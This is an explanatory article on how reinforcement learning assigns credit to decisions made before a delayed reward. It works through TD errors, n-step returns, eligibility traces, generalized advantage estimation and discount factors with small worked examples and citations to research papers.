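# How Distance in Time from Reward Affects What Reinforcement Learning Strengthens

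## What does it mean for a reward to strengthen an earlier decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that behavior that leads to high rewards becomes more frequent. Engineers have used it to play board games and video games, steer stratospheric balloons and design circuits, and companies now use it to train language models. The reward often comes after many decisions, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for how much the reward should strengthen each one.

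In a small task that shows the problem, an agent starts in a room with a key, which it can take or leave. It then crosses eight more rooms. In each, it can keep to the left or right wall, and the choice has no effect. The agent finally reaches a door, which it can try or walk past. The door opens only if the agent has the key, and opening it gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) uses a key-to-door task of this kind as its example of an action that leads to reward only if the right actions follow it.

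### Returns, values and advantages

The agent's *policy* is its rule of behavior: for every situation s, a probability π(a | s) for each available action a. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, so changing the policy means changing the network's parameters, written θ. One run of the task, from key to door, is an *episode*. The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards that follow the decision at that step:

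Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The sum runs to the end of the episode, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The arithmetic is simplest with γ = 1, because delay then doesn't shrink the reward. In that case, an agent that takes the key and opens the door has a return of 1 from its first decision, its last, and every choice of wall in between.

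Returns vary from run to run because the policy involves chance. Suppose the agent currently takes the key half the time and, when it has the key, tries the door half the time. A *value estimate* V(s) is a learned prediction of the return from a situation, and in this task the correct values are easy to work out: 1/4 at the start, 1/2 in every room once the agent holds the key, 0 once it has left the key behind. The *advantage* of an action is the average return after taking it, Q(s, a), minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it:

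A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Taking the key has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Opening the door has an advantage of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Either wall has an advantage of 0.

A learner does not start out with these averages and has to estimate them from experience. Many methods build their estimates from the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The TD error is the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate of the next situation, minus the value estimate of the present one. It roughly measures how much a single step improved the outlook. When the value estimates are right, picking up the key produces a TD error of 1/4, nine steps before the door gives its reward. When the estimates are all still zero, as they might be before any learning, picking up the key produces a TD error of zero, and the TD error at the door equals the full reward.

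| Decision in a successful episode | Return after it | True advantage | TD error while all value estimates are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Choose a wall (eight times) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

### The policy-gradient update

Each column of that table is a possible answer to the question of how much credit a decision should get. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a general form of the update that has room for any of them. The algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to

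Σₜ Ψₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took at step t. Ψₜ, the credit weight, is a single number. The update makes that action more likely in that situation if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. At this level, saying that a reward strengthened an earlier decision means only that the reward raised the decision's Ψ.

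Schulman and colleagues list six choices for Ψ: the total reward of the episode, the reward that comes after the decision, that same quantity minus a baseline, the action's average return Q, the advantage, and the TD error that correct values would give. All six produce the same update on average, but some are noisier than others. With the plain return as the weight, keeping to the left wall earns a 1 in every successful run. The right wall earns the same, so the two pushes cancel over many episodes, but over a few dozen they may not, and the agent can learn a meaningless preference for one wall. The advantage gives both walls a 0 straight away, and it has almost the lowest variance of any choice. But it has to be estimated, and a wrong estimate can bias the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, since even unlimited data may not repair it.

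In the table, the true advantage gives the door twice the credit of the key within a successful episode. But the agent meets the key in every episode and reaches the door holding the key in only half of them, so the two effects cancel. Let k be the chance of taking the key and d the chance of trying the door while holding it. The chance of reward is then k × d. With both at 1/2, raising either by 0.01 raises the chance of reward by 0.005. If each choice has its own parameter, the exact gradient therefore pushes the two equally hard, and the nine-step delay does not weaken the push toward taking the key.

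The balance depends on the rest of the policy. If the agent nearly always takes the key but tries the door only one time in ten, a reward strengthens trying the door more than taking the key. Delay itself doesn't cause this difference, because if the two probabilities were swapped, the reward would strengthen taking the key more. Pignatelli and colleagues make a related point that picking up a key means little under a policy that does not go on to open the door.

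### The credit assignment problem

Unlike in this small task, people generally can't see which decisions mattered. Dividing the credit for an outcome among the decisions that led to it is called the credit assignment problem. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with chess, where the agent receives +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game and nothing before. Earlier moves contributed to a win along with the last one, but the reward doesn't indicate which ones. Schulman and colleagues note that behavioral psychologists knew of the same problem by 1943 and called it the distal reward problem.

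An agent can perform perfectly while its estimates of what caused its success are wrong. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a toy environment in which the first move alone decides the outcome. Every later move is optimal because none can change the result, but for the same reason none contributes to it. The same is true of the choice of wall in the key task. If an agent wrongly credits such moves, the error may become apparent only when the environment changes.

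### Three kinds of distance from reward

Distance from reward can be a matter of clock time, of intervening decisions, or of causal links.

The index t in the formulas counts decisions, not clock time, so an agent that makes ten decisions a second gets the same update as one that makes one a week, provided the sequence is the same. Clock time affects an artificial learner only where its designers tie the steps to a clock. Psychologists, by contrast, measure delay in clock time. The definition of delayed reinforcement that Pignatelli and colleagues take from the behavioral literature refers to the time between a response and the delivery of its reward.

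Discounting and most other mechanisms in reinforcement learning depend on the number of decisions between an action and its reward. The key is nine decisions away from the reward, so with γ = 0.9 the return at the key would be 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, compared with 1 at the door.

The number of causal links between a decision and its reward is another separate measure. The key lets the agent open the door, and opening the door brings the reward, so there are two links whether there are eight rooms in between or eight hundred. If the key were replaced with a lever that gives a reward of 1 nine steps after the agent pulls it, whatever the agent does in the meantime, the number of decisions would be the same but there would be only one link. If the key instead opened a chest holding a second key, which opened a cupboard holding a third, there would be more links but not necessarily more steps.

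Pignatelli and colleagues separate the key case from the lever case because they require different things of a learner. With the lever, every decision after the pull is irrelevant and should be ignored. A method that assigns credit by closeness in time will instead reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing when the reward arrived. With the key, the last action does deserve credit, so the same method is at least half right. According to their survey, the field has no agreed way to diagnose delayed effects. A finding that "delay impairs learning" could therefore be about any of the three distances, and an experiment that lengthens one often lengthens another.

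### Strengthening an action, a computation or a goal

The update formula describes the agent only by π(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in situation s. People who discuss what reward does to an agent often mean something stronger, such as that reward strengthens the internal computation that led to the action, or that it strengthens a lasting goal.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment then makes the thoughts that led to eating the pizza more likely to recur, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Turner originally applied the same idea to policy-gradient methods, claiming that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this claim in November 2022 as not true in general. The corrected essay claims only that reward makes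 certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

The correction seems right. The gradient adjusts whatever parameters would raise the action's probability, and those may lie in parts of the network that had little to do with the original choice. Suppose the agent took the key through a one-in-a-hundred accident of random sampling, while everything in the network favored leaving it. There was no key-seeking computation to strengthen, but the update still makes taking the key more likely. In the usual softmax output layer, the push on the chosen action's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so this accident gets a factor of 0.99, while an action with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. The update does change the network's computations, so Turner's claim that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" still holds in a loose sense, but the credit weight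 does not determine which computations change, and that has to be studied empirically.

Goals are further removed from what a reward directly strengthens, and the word has two meanings. In the formal theory, a goal is part of the task. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt a definition of it as a ranking of possible histories, which a reward function can represent under mild conditions. A goal in the *agent* would be a disposition that steers its choices toward some outcome across many situations, including new ones. After enough training, the agent in the example takes the key and opens the door almost every time. It might be pursuing keys, open doors, the far end of the building, or the reward itself. In training, these all lead to the same actions and the same return, so the update does not depend on which one the agent is pursuing. Finding out would require changing the environment, for example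 by scattering keys in a building with no doors or leaving the door ajar.

Turner makes much the same point with an example in which the target is the only red object around, so selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red things. He concludes that there is no special reason to expect the agent to pursue reward. One reviewer accepted the essay's basic point but was sympathetic to the objection that there are reasons to take reward-maximization seriously as a hypothesis. The update formula doesn't settle whether the agent will come to pursue reward.

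This matters for any claim that training makes agents shortsighted. Even if the door got far more credit than the key, the agent would not necessarily value doors over keys. It might just have learned the door part first. Inferring values from credit requires a further argument about how networks generalize. Shard theory is one attempt at such an argument, and it holds that values grow out of the influences on decisions that past rewards reinforced.

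### Does the earlier decision get less?

Most learning algorithms favor recent decisions by design. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, call this the recency heuristic, meaning that the closer in time something was to a reward, the more reinforcement it should get. This is a reasonable assumption for a learner that knows nothing about its environment, since effects tend to follow soon after their causes. The strong version of the heuristic requires the weight to fall with every step of elapsed time, while the weak version requires only that it never rise. All the widely used ways of estimating returns in TD learning, including n-step returns and eligibility traces, satisfy at least the weak version.

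But the weights in these methods depend on the time between a decision and later *TD errors*, which need not occur when the reward does. Once the value estimates are accurate, picking up the key produces a TD error immediately. So the heuristic alone does not show that picking up the key is strengthened less.

When k and d are both 1/2, the key and the door matter equally, in the sense that a small improvement in either raises the expected return by the same amount. The exact undiscounted gradient also credits them equally. But practical algorithms discount, and they use value estimates that are wrong for much of training. Do these algorithms give less credit to the earlier of two decisions that matter equally to a reward?

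## How do n-step returns and eligibility traces pass reward back to earlier decisions?

Practical algorithms often give less credit to the earlier of two equally important decisions, at least early in training. Much of this shortfall comes from how they learn value estimates, which is easiest to see in a task with no decisions.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the first of ten states in a row, moves forward one state per step, and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves the tenth, which ends the episode. There is no other reward, γ is 1, and every value estimate starts at 0. Since every episode ends in the reward, the correct value of every state is 1. The methods differ in how quickly the estimates reach 1 and in what order.

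### One-step TD

The simplest method, one-step TD, adjusts the estimate for a state as soon as the agent has moved on from it:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Here δₜ is the TD error, as before, and the learning rate α, which sets how far the estimate moves, is 0.5.

In the first episode, the agent moves from the first state to the second and gets no reward. Both states have estimates of 0, so the TD error is 0. The same happens on the next eight moves. When the agent leaves the tenth state, it gets the reward, the TD error is 1, and the estimate for the tenth state rises to 0.5. The other nine estimates are still 0.

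In the second episode, the move from the ninth state to the tenth produces a TD error of 0.5, because the tenth state's estimate is now 0.5. The ninth state's estimate rises to 0.25, although the agent has never received a reward there. The tenth state's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the estimates for the first eight states are still 0.

Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. It moves the effect of the reward back one state per episode. The first state's estimate stays at 0 until the tenth episode, when it reaches about 0.001, and it takes 19 episodes to reach 0.5.

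### n-step and Monte Carlo returns

An n-step return adds up n real rewards before it relies on an estimate:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The method moves V(sₜ) toward this target, again by a fraction α of the gap. With n = 3, the targets for the eighth, ninth and tenth states include the final reward, so the first episode raises all three values to 0.5. In the second episode, the values of the fifth, sixth and seventh states rise to 0.25, because each target includes the estimate of 0.5 from three states ahead. The effect of the reward still moves backward, but by three states per episode.

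If n is large enough to reach the end of the episode, the target contains no estimate and is just the return the agent actually got, called the Monte Carlo return. In the example, this return is 1 from every state, so the first episode raises all ten estimates to 0.5 and the second raises them to 0.75. With γ = 1, distance from the reward makes no difference to this method.

The gap between an n-step return and the current estimate is also a sum of TD errors:

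Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

Summing the discounted TD errors over n steps cancels the value estimates between the first and last states, because each TD error adds the estimate for the next state and the following one subtracts it. An n-step return therefore includes the next n TD errors, discounted only by γ, and leaves out all later ones.

### The λ-return and eligibility traces

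Instead of settling on one n, an algorithm can average the returns of every length. The λ-return does this with weights that shrink by a factor λ, the trace decay, for each additional step:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. With λ = 0, only the one-step return is left, and as λ approaches 1, the average approaches the Monte Carlo return.

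Writing each return as a sum of TD errors makes the average much simpler. The TD error that occurs l steps after the present one is part of every return longer than l steps. Those returns have a combined weight of (1 − λ)(λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + …), which equals λˡ. Therefore

Gₜ^λ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 0.9 in the row of ten states, the only nonzero TD error in the first episode occurs when the agent leaves the tenth state, nine steps after it left the first. This error has a weight of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, for the first state. The learning rate of 0.5 halves that, so the first state's estimate rises to about 0.19.

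As written, the formula needs TD errors that haven't happened yet. Eligibility traces give the same result while looking only backward. The algorithm keeps a number e(s) for every state, starting at 0, and does three things at each step:

1. It multiplies every trace by γλ.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the state the agent is in.
3. It computes the TD error δₜ and changes every estimate at once: V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s).

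This algorithm is TD(λ). When the agent leaves the tenth state, that state's trace is 1, the ninth's is 0.9, the eighth's is 0.81 and the first's is 0.39. The TD error of 1 then raises each state's estimate by half that state's trace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trace as "a fading memory of recently visited states" and says its practical advantage is that the algorithm needn't store the whole episode. The forward and backward calculations agree exactly if the estimates stay fixed during an episode. They also agree here, because the agent visits each state only once. *Truncating Temporal Differences* calls λ a "recency factor", which fits this example because more recently visited states get larger updates.

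| Method | First state after 1 and 2 episodes | Seventh state | Ninth state | Tenth state | Episodes until the first state reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.75 | 19 |
| 3-step return | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 7 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.19, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.70 | 0.5, 0.75 | 3 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 1 |

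All four methods eventually reach the same estimates. Under one-step TD, for example, the tenth state's estimate stops changing only when it equals 1, the ninth's only when it equals the tenth's, and so on back to the first. More generally, *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) states that when an algorithm stores a separate estimate for each state, λ affects how fast it learns but not the values it finally reaches. If a neural network cannot represent every value exactly, λ can also affect the final estimates.

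Reversing the fading to give distant states, and so early decisions, more weight can make the value estimates diverge. Daley and colleagues tested about the mildest rule of this kind, a version of one-step TD in which each state learns from the TD error one step after its own. Their test environment has two states and no rewards, so both correct values are 0. With γ = 0.9 and a 60 percent chance of switching states at each step, the estimates move further and further from 0 unless they start out equal.

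This happens because the delayed rule can push an estimate further in the wrong direction. Suppose the first state's estimate is too high and the second's is too low. The agent usually goes from the first state to the second, where the TD error is positive because the estimate there is too low. The delayed rule adds this error to the first state's estimate, raising it further. Daley and colleagues prove that errors can't keep growing this way if the weights never rise with elapsed time. Rising weights don't always cause such growth, but they remove the guarantee. This is a mathematical reason for making the weights fade, besides the assumption that effects tend to follow soon after their causes.

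### Why not always use Monte Carlo returns?

Monte Carlo performs best by far in the table, but only because the task has no randomness. If a coin toss added or subtracted 1 at each of the ten steps, the correct values would stay the same, since the tosses average out. But the full return from the first state would include ten tosses and have a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the reward the agent is supposed to learn about. The 3-step target would include three tosses and have a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the one-step target would include one toss and have a standard deviation of 1. For the λ-return with λ = 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 2.2.

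Shorter returns are less noisy because they replace the rest of the episode with an estimate, but they are biased whenever that estimate is wrong. At the start of training, the one-step target for the first state averages 0 when it should be 1, no matter how many coin tosses the agent sees. Raising λ reduces this bias but adds noise.

The n-step return and the λ-return make this trade somewhat differently. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares them on a random walk, pairing each n with a λ that should correct errors at the same rate. At small learning rates the two perform almost the same, because the algorithm averages over many episodes and the noise mostly cancels. At large learning rates, error grows much more sharply with the n-step return than with the λ-return.

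Daley and colleagues tested which feature of the λ-return makes it perform well. They used a row of 19 states in which the agent starts in the middle and moves at random until it reaches an end worth −1 or +1. When they cut the λ-return off after 10 or 20 steps, adjusting λ to keep the expected rate of learning about the same, it did worse at large learning rates. When they made the weights fall in steps instead of smoothly, it did slightly better. The benefit seems to come from the small weight that a TD error still carries for states visited long before, not from the smooth preference for recent states.

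### Generalized advantage estimation

Up to this point the reward has changed only predictions. To change decisions, a policy-gradient algorithm needs a credit weight Ψₜ for each action. Schulman and colleagues proposed a way to calculate it that they call generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

TD(λ) uses this same sum to correct the value estimate for a state, while GAE uses it as Ψₜ, the credit for the action taken in that state. With λ = 0, the credit is just the action's own TD error. With λ = 1, it is the whole discounted return that followed the action, minus the value estimate for the state in which the agent acted.

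Schulman and colleagues tested different values of γ and λ on simulated robots. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. For a four-legged robot, they fixed γ at 0.995, and λ = 0.96 did better than λ = 0. When the task was to stand up from lying down, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. They conclude that λ = 0 is too biased for tasks like these.

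With these settings, γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, a TD error loses almost two thirds of its weight in 22 steps. Each simulated step lasted a hundredth of a second, so this takes less than a quarter of a second, which is surprisingly short for episodes of up to 20 seconds. With the discount factor alone, the same loss would take about two seconds. λ does not cut off rewards the way γ does. If it did, it would be hard to see how passing errors back over such a short time could help.

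### When an early choice gets its credit at once

GAE weights later TD errors rather than rewards, so an early decision such as taking the key can receive credit immediately if the value estimates are accurate.

The credit a choice receives depends on the value estimates. Suppose the agent can choose in the first state between continuing along the row as before and stepping into a second row of the same length that ends without a reward. It picks each half the time and has no other choices to make. The correct values are 1/2 at the fork, 1 along the rewarded row and 0 along the other. If the estimates equal these values, stepping onto the rewarded row immediately produces a TD error of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and stepping onto the other row produces −1/2. Every later TD error is 0, including the one when the reward arrives, because the outcome is certain from the second state on. Since λ only reduces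 the weight of these later errors, the choice at the fork gets exactly the right credit whatever λ is.

Before training, all the estimates are 0, so the choice gets credit only through the TD error at the end of the row, with a weight of 0.9⁹.

The stages in between follow a simple formula. What matters for the policy is the difference in credit between the two options, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the average update. Suppose that the estimates along the rewarded row have reached a fraction f of their correct value, while those along the other row are still 0, as they should be. Stepping onto the rewarded row then contributes f, and the leftover error of 1 − f at the end of the row contributes the rest, reduced by nine steps of λ:

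difference in credit = f + (1 − f)λ⁹

With λ = 0.9, this is 0.39 when f is 0, 0.69 when f is 0.5, 0.94 when f is 0.9, and 1 when the estimates are right. If the agent could instead forfeit the reward in the tenth state, the difference between collecting and forfeiting it would be 1 from the first episode, because that difference would not depend on any value estimate. So in this task, the recency bias that λ causes is the credit lost to errors in the value estimates, and it shrinks in proportion to those errors.

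Schulman and colleagues generalize this argument with a response function, which measures how much an action now changes the expected reward l steps later. At the fork, the response to choosing the rewarded row is 0 for the first nine steps and 1/2 on the tenth. If the TD errors are treated as the rewards and the value estimates are correct, the whole response moves to the moment of the action. A steep discount then loses no signal, because the later terms contain only noise. This explains how a reach of a quarter of a second could be enough for a walking robot, because the value estimates already include the longer-term consequences. It also explains why the best λ in their experiments was well below the best γ. λ biases the update only when the value estimates are wrong, whereas a γ below 1 biases it even when they are perfect, at least if the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total.

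Methods that rely on closeness in time can also reinforce irrelevant actions near the reward, as in the lever case. Pignatelli and colleagues say this problem occurs in the early, exploratory stages of learning, which agrees with the calculation above. An irrelevant action in the tenth state gets full credit in the first episode but almost none once the estimate for that state is close to 1.

Accurate value estimates help only if they can reflect what the decision changed. Suppose the two rows look identical to the agent, and it does not remember which way it went. The best possible estimate is then 1/2 in every state of both rows. The estimate does not change at the fork, and the only nonzero TD errors come at the end, 1/2 on one row and −1/2 on the other. The difference in credit for the choice stays at 0.9⁹, or 0.39, however long training goes on. Reducing this bias requires raising λ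 or giving the agent a memory. Value estimates also describe the current policy, so they become slightly out of date each time it changes. This problem is milder, but it occurs even when the agent can see everything it needs.

### The order of learning

Even where the bias eventually disappears, it may have a lasting effect because the agent acts on biased credit until then. Bootstrapping methods correct their estimates near the reward first and then work backward, so the agent gets dependable credit for its last decisions before its first ones, and changes its behavior near the reward first. That behavior determines what it experiences next. By the time the agent can evaluate its early decisions properly, its evaluation depends on the habits it has already formed near the reward.

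In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained agents on a large grid with a single goal, using Q-learning, a one-step method that estimates the value of each action. The researchers tracked the distance from the starting point to the "value front", the nearest state whose value was no longer 0. The front moved from the goal back toward the start as the agent completed more episodes.

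They also found that they could speed up the backward spread by returning the agent to the start at random moments, without any update for the jump itself. This removed long, wandering routes to the goal, so each completed episode carried the front further. The speed of the spread thus depends on which experience the agent gathers. But the agent moved at random throughout training, so what it had learned never influenced where it went, and the result does not test the second part of the argument.

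The evidence on that part is less direct. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) study how learning and data collection affect each other when an agent controls its own future experience. They focus on function approximation, where states share a set of parameters, such as a neural network, instead of each having a separate entry. They find that the agent can then learn one thing at a time, with plateaus in between, even where learning several things in parallel would be better. This supports the idea that early successes crowd out other learning, but it doesn't show that the behavior nearest the reward comes first.

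*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows how behavior affects learning with the example of an agent that has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Late in training, the agent has good value estimates along its usual routes but has not learned the values of distant states that it rarely or never visits. Early in training, it has learned that the cliff is bad but not where the goal is. The agent therefore first learns behavior close to the rewards and penalties it already encounters, which may be far from the final goal.

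In another variation on the row of ten states, the order could change the outcome. The agent can pick up a tool in the first state, and the tenth state has two exits. The first exit always gives a reward of 1, and the second gives 3 if the agent has the tool and nothing otherwise. At the start, the agent takes the tool one time in five and picks each exit half the time, whether or not it has the tool.

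The second exit gives an average reward of 0.6, so the agent has a reason to prefer the first. Taking the tool makes a larger difference, since the average reward is 2 with it and 0.5 without it. For a choice between two options with a softmax output, the average push is p(1 − p) times the difference in credit, where p is the probability of one of them. With exact credit, the push is 0.24 toward the tool and 0.10 toward the first exit, and the agent learns to take the tool before it settles on the first exit. Once it takes the tool more than a third of the time, the second exit becomes the better one, and the agent eventually gets a reward of 3 per episode.

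Under one-step TD with estimates that start at 0, the choice of exit gets its credit immediately. Credit for taking the tool has to move back through nine states, and it moves one state per episode in which the agent has the tool, so this takes about 45 episodes. By then the agent may be using the first exit almost every time. If so, the tool is almost useless to it, even accurate value estimates will give almost no credit for taking it, and the agent will keep getting 1 instead of 3.

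This outcome depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail. The value estimates have to start out uninformative and improve through bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues instead fitted their value estimates to full returns, which would change the estimates for the whole row at once. Rewards have to be rare, since an agent that gets useful feedback along the way doesn't have to wait for credit to travel back. The agent also has to treat the tenth state in much the same way with or without the tool. If it treated the two cases separately, it would learn that the second exit gives a reward of 3 when it is carrying the tool, and credit for the tool would follow. Finally, the agent has to stop exploring before the slower credit arrives.

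A result from Zhou and colleagues bears on this last assumption. On a second grid, which had a cliff and gusts of wind, their agents took random actions half the time throughout training. Learning was again faster when the agent was reset to the start, but it ended up with the same policy with or without resets.

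## Does discounting change what an agent wants, or only how it learns?

The trace decay λ, like those random resets, usually affects learning speed but not which policy the agent learns. The discount factor γ is part of the definition of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 3 after 100 steps. The discounted returns are γ¹⁰ and 3γ¹⁰⁰, so the later reward is worth more only if 3γ⁹⁰ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.988.

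| γ | Reward of 1 after 10 steps | Reward of 3 after 100 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.40 | Earlier reward |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 | Later reward |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 2.71 | Later reward |

With γ at 0.98, the agent learns to take the smaller reward, and more training only makes it do so more consistently. Setting λ to 1 doesn't change this, because the full return contains the same discount. With γ at 1, the correct value of the later reward is three times that of the smaller one, whatever λ is. A low λ may slow learning, but the agent will choose the later reward once its value estimates are accurate.

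### Effective horizon and half-life

People usually summarize a discount factor γ by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … The horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weights shrink gradually. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate reward.

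The *half-life*, ln 2 / (−ln γ), is the number of steps over which a reward loses half its weight. It is about 69 steps when γ is 0.99 and 693 when γ is 0.999. In the example, the later reward comes 90 steps after the earlier one, which reduces its relative weight to 0.40 when γ is 0.99 and to 0.16 when γ is 0.98. Because the later reward is three times as large, its discounted value is still higher than the earlier reward's when γ is 0.99, but lower when γ is 0.98.

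As γ rises, an agent's preference can switch from one option to another and then back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is better for very small and very large values of γ and the right branch is better in between. This can happen when one branch gives rewards both early and late. For example, a branch that gives a reward of 1 immediately and 4 two steps later is better than a branch that gives 4.5 after one step only when γ is below about 0.30 or above about 0.82.

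### Discounting as a way to learn from limited data

Engineers often discount even when they don't care about delay, because distant rewards make returns noisy. If every step of a very long task added or subtracted 1 at random, the discounted return would have a standard deviation of 2.3 with γ at 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999. A decision that changes the next reward by 1 is much easier to evaluate when γ is 0.9 than when it is 0.999.

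A low γ can also prevent overfitting. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and then computes the best policy for that model. They distinguished the discount factor that defines good performance, γ_eval, from the one the agent plans with, γ. Setting γ below γ_eval can help because the model contains errors, and a planner that looks further ahead has more opportunities to exploit them.

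The effect is clearest at γ = 0, where only the immediate reward matters. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, the same policy is then best whatever the transitions between states, so errors in the planner's estimates of those transitions can't change its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal depending on the transitions, and the planner can pick the wrong one. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of potentially optimal policies grows from 1 to at least 256 when γ is high enough. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that this number appears to rise gradually, so small changes in γ can give fine control over overfitting.

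Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the loss from planning this way is no more than

(1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)) R_max + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SA·N_γ/ε) / 2n)

R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N_γ is the number of candidate policies, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The term before the plus sign limits the loss from planning with too short a horizon. The term after it limits the loss from errors in the model, and it shrinks with more data but grows steeply with γ. If γ_eval is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 R_max and divides the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the second by 100. These worst-case limits are very loose, since no policy can lose more than 100 R_max in total, but they show that the best γ depends on how much data there is.

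Experiments support this. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behavior. They measured performance with γ_eval at 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. They found a similar pattern in a planner that had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it. Its best lookahead depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

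The argument also applies to agents that don't plan with a model. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it the same and adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages overfitting. How much lowering γ helps depends on the amount of data and how well the data cover the environment.

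### When is a lower γ harmless?

A γ chosen only to reduce noise is harmless if it doesn't change how the agent's options rank. In the key-to-door task, taking the key is the best policy for every γ above 0, because there is no competing reward. Discounting weakens the credit for taking the key and may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. If picking up the key carries a penalty of 0.5, however, the best policy depends on γ. With γ at 0.9, the reward at the door is worth 0.39 when the agent decides about the key, so the agent does best to leave it. With γ at 0.95, the reward is worth 0.63, so the agent does best to take it.

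*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states the condition more generally. If one path through the environment is best in both the short and the long term, every way of discounting leads to the same optimal policy. The choice of γ matters when a smaller reward nearby competes with a larger one further away. It can also matter when there is only one reward. An undiscounted agent gets the same return whether it reaches a goal in 9 steps or 90, but with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.91 after 9 steps and 0.40 after 90. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to hurry, which its designers may not have intended.

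The designers' reason for discounting doesn't affect the update. If they set γ to 0.98 to reduce noise, the agent in the opening example takes the smaller reward, just as it would if they had wanted an impatient agent. More data doesn't correct this unless they also raise γ. Researchers have measured a loss of this kind in language-model agents trained with γ = 0.95, which has a half-life of under 14 steps. Others see shortsightedness as an advantage and propose γ = 0 as a safety measure.

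Still, this doesn't mean the trained agent has a discount rate among its goals, since the policy network doesn't use γ after training. An agent trained with γ = 0.98 has learned to take the smaller reward in the situations it met. It might also choose quick rewards in unfamiliar situations, or it might have learned something narrower, such as always going left at that fork.

Recent work treats choosing the discount factor γ as a compromise between foresight and stable learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), larger values of γ helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) warns that lowering γ isn't feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, as when an agent has to reach a distant goal.

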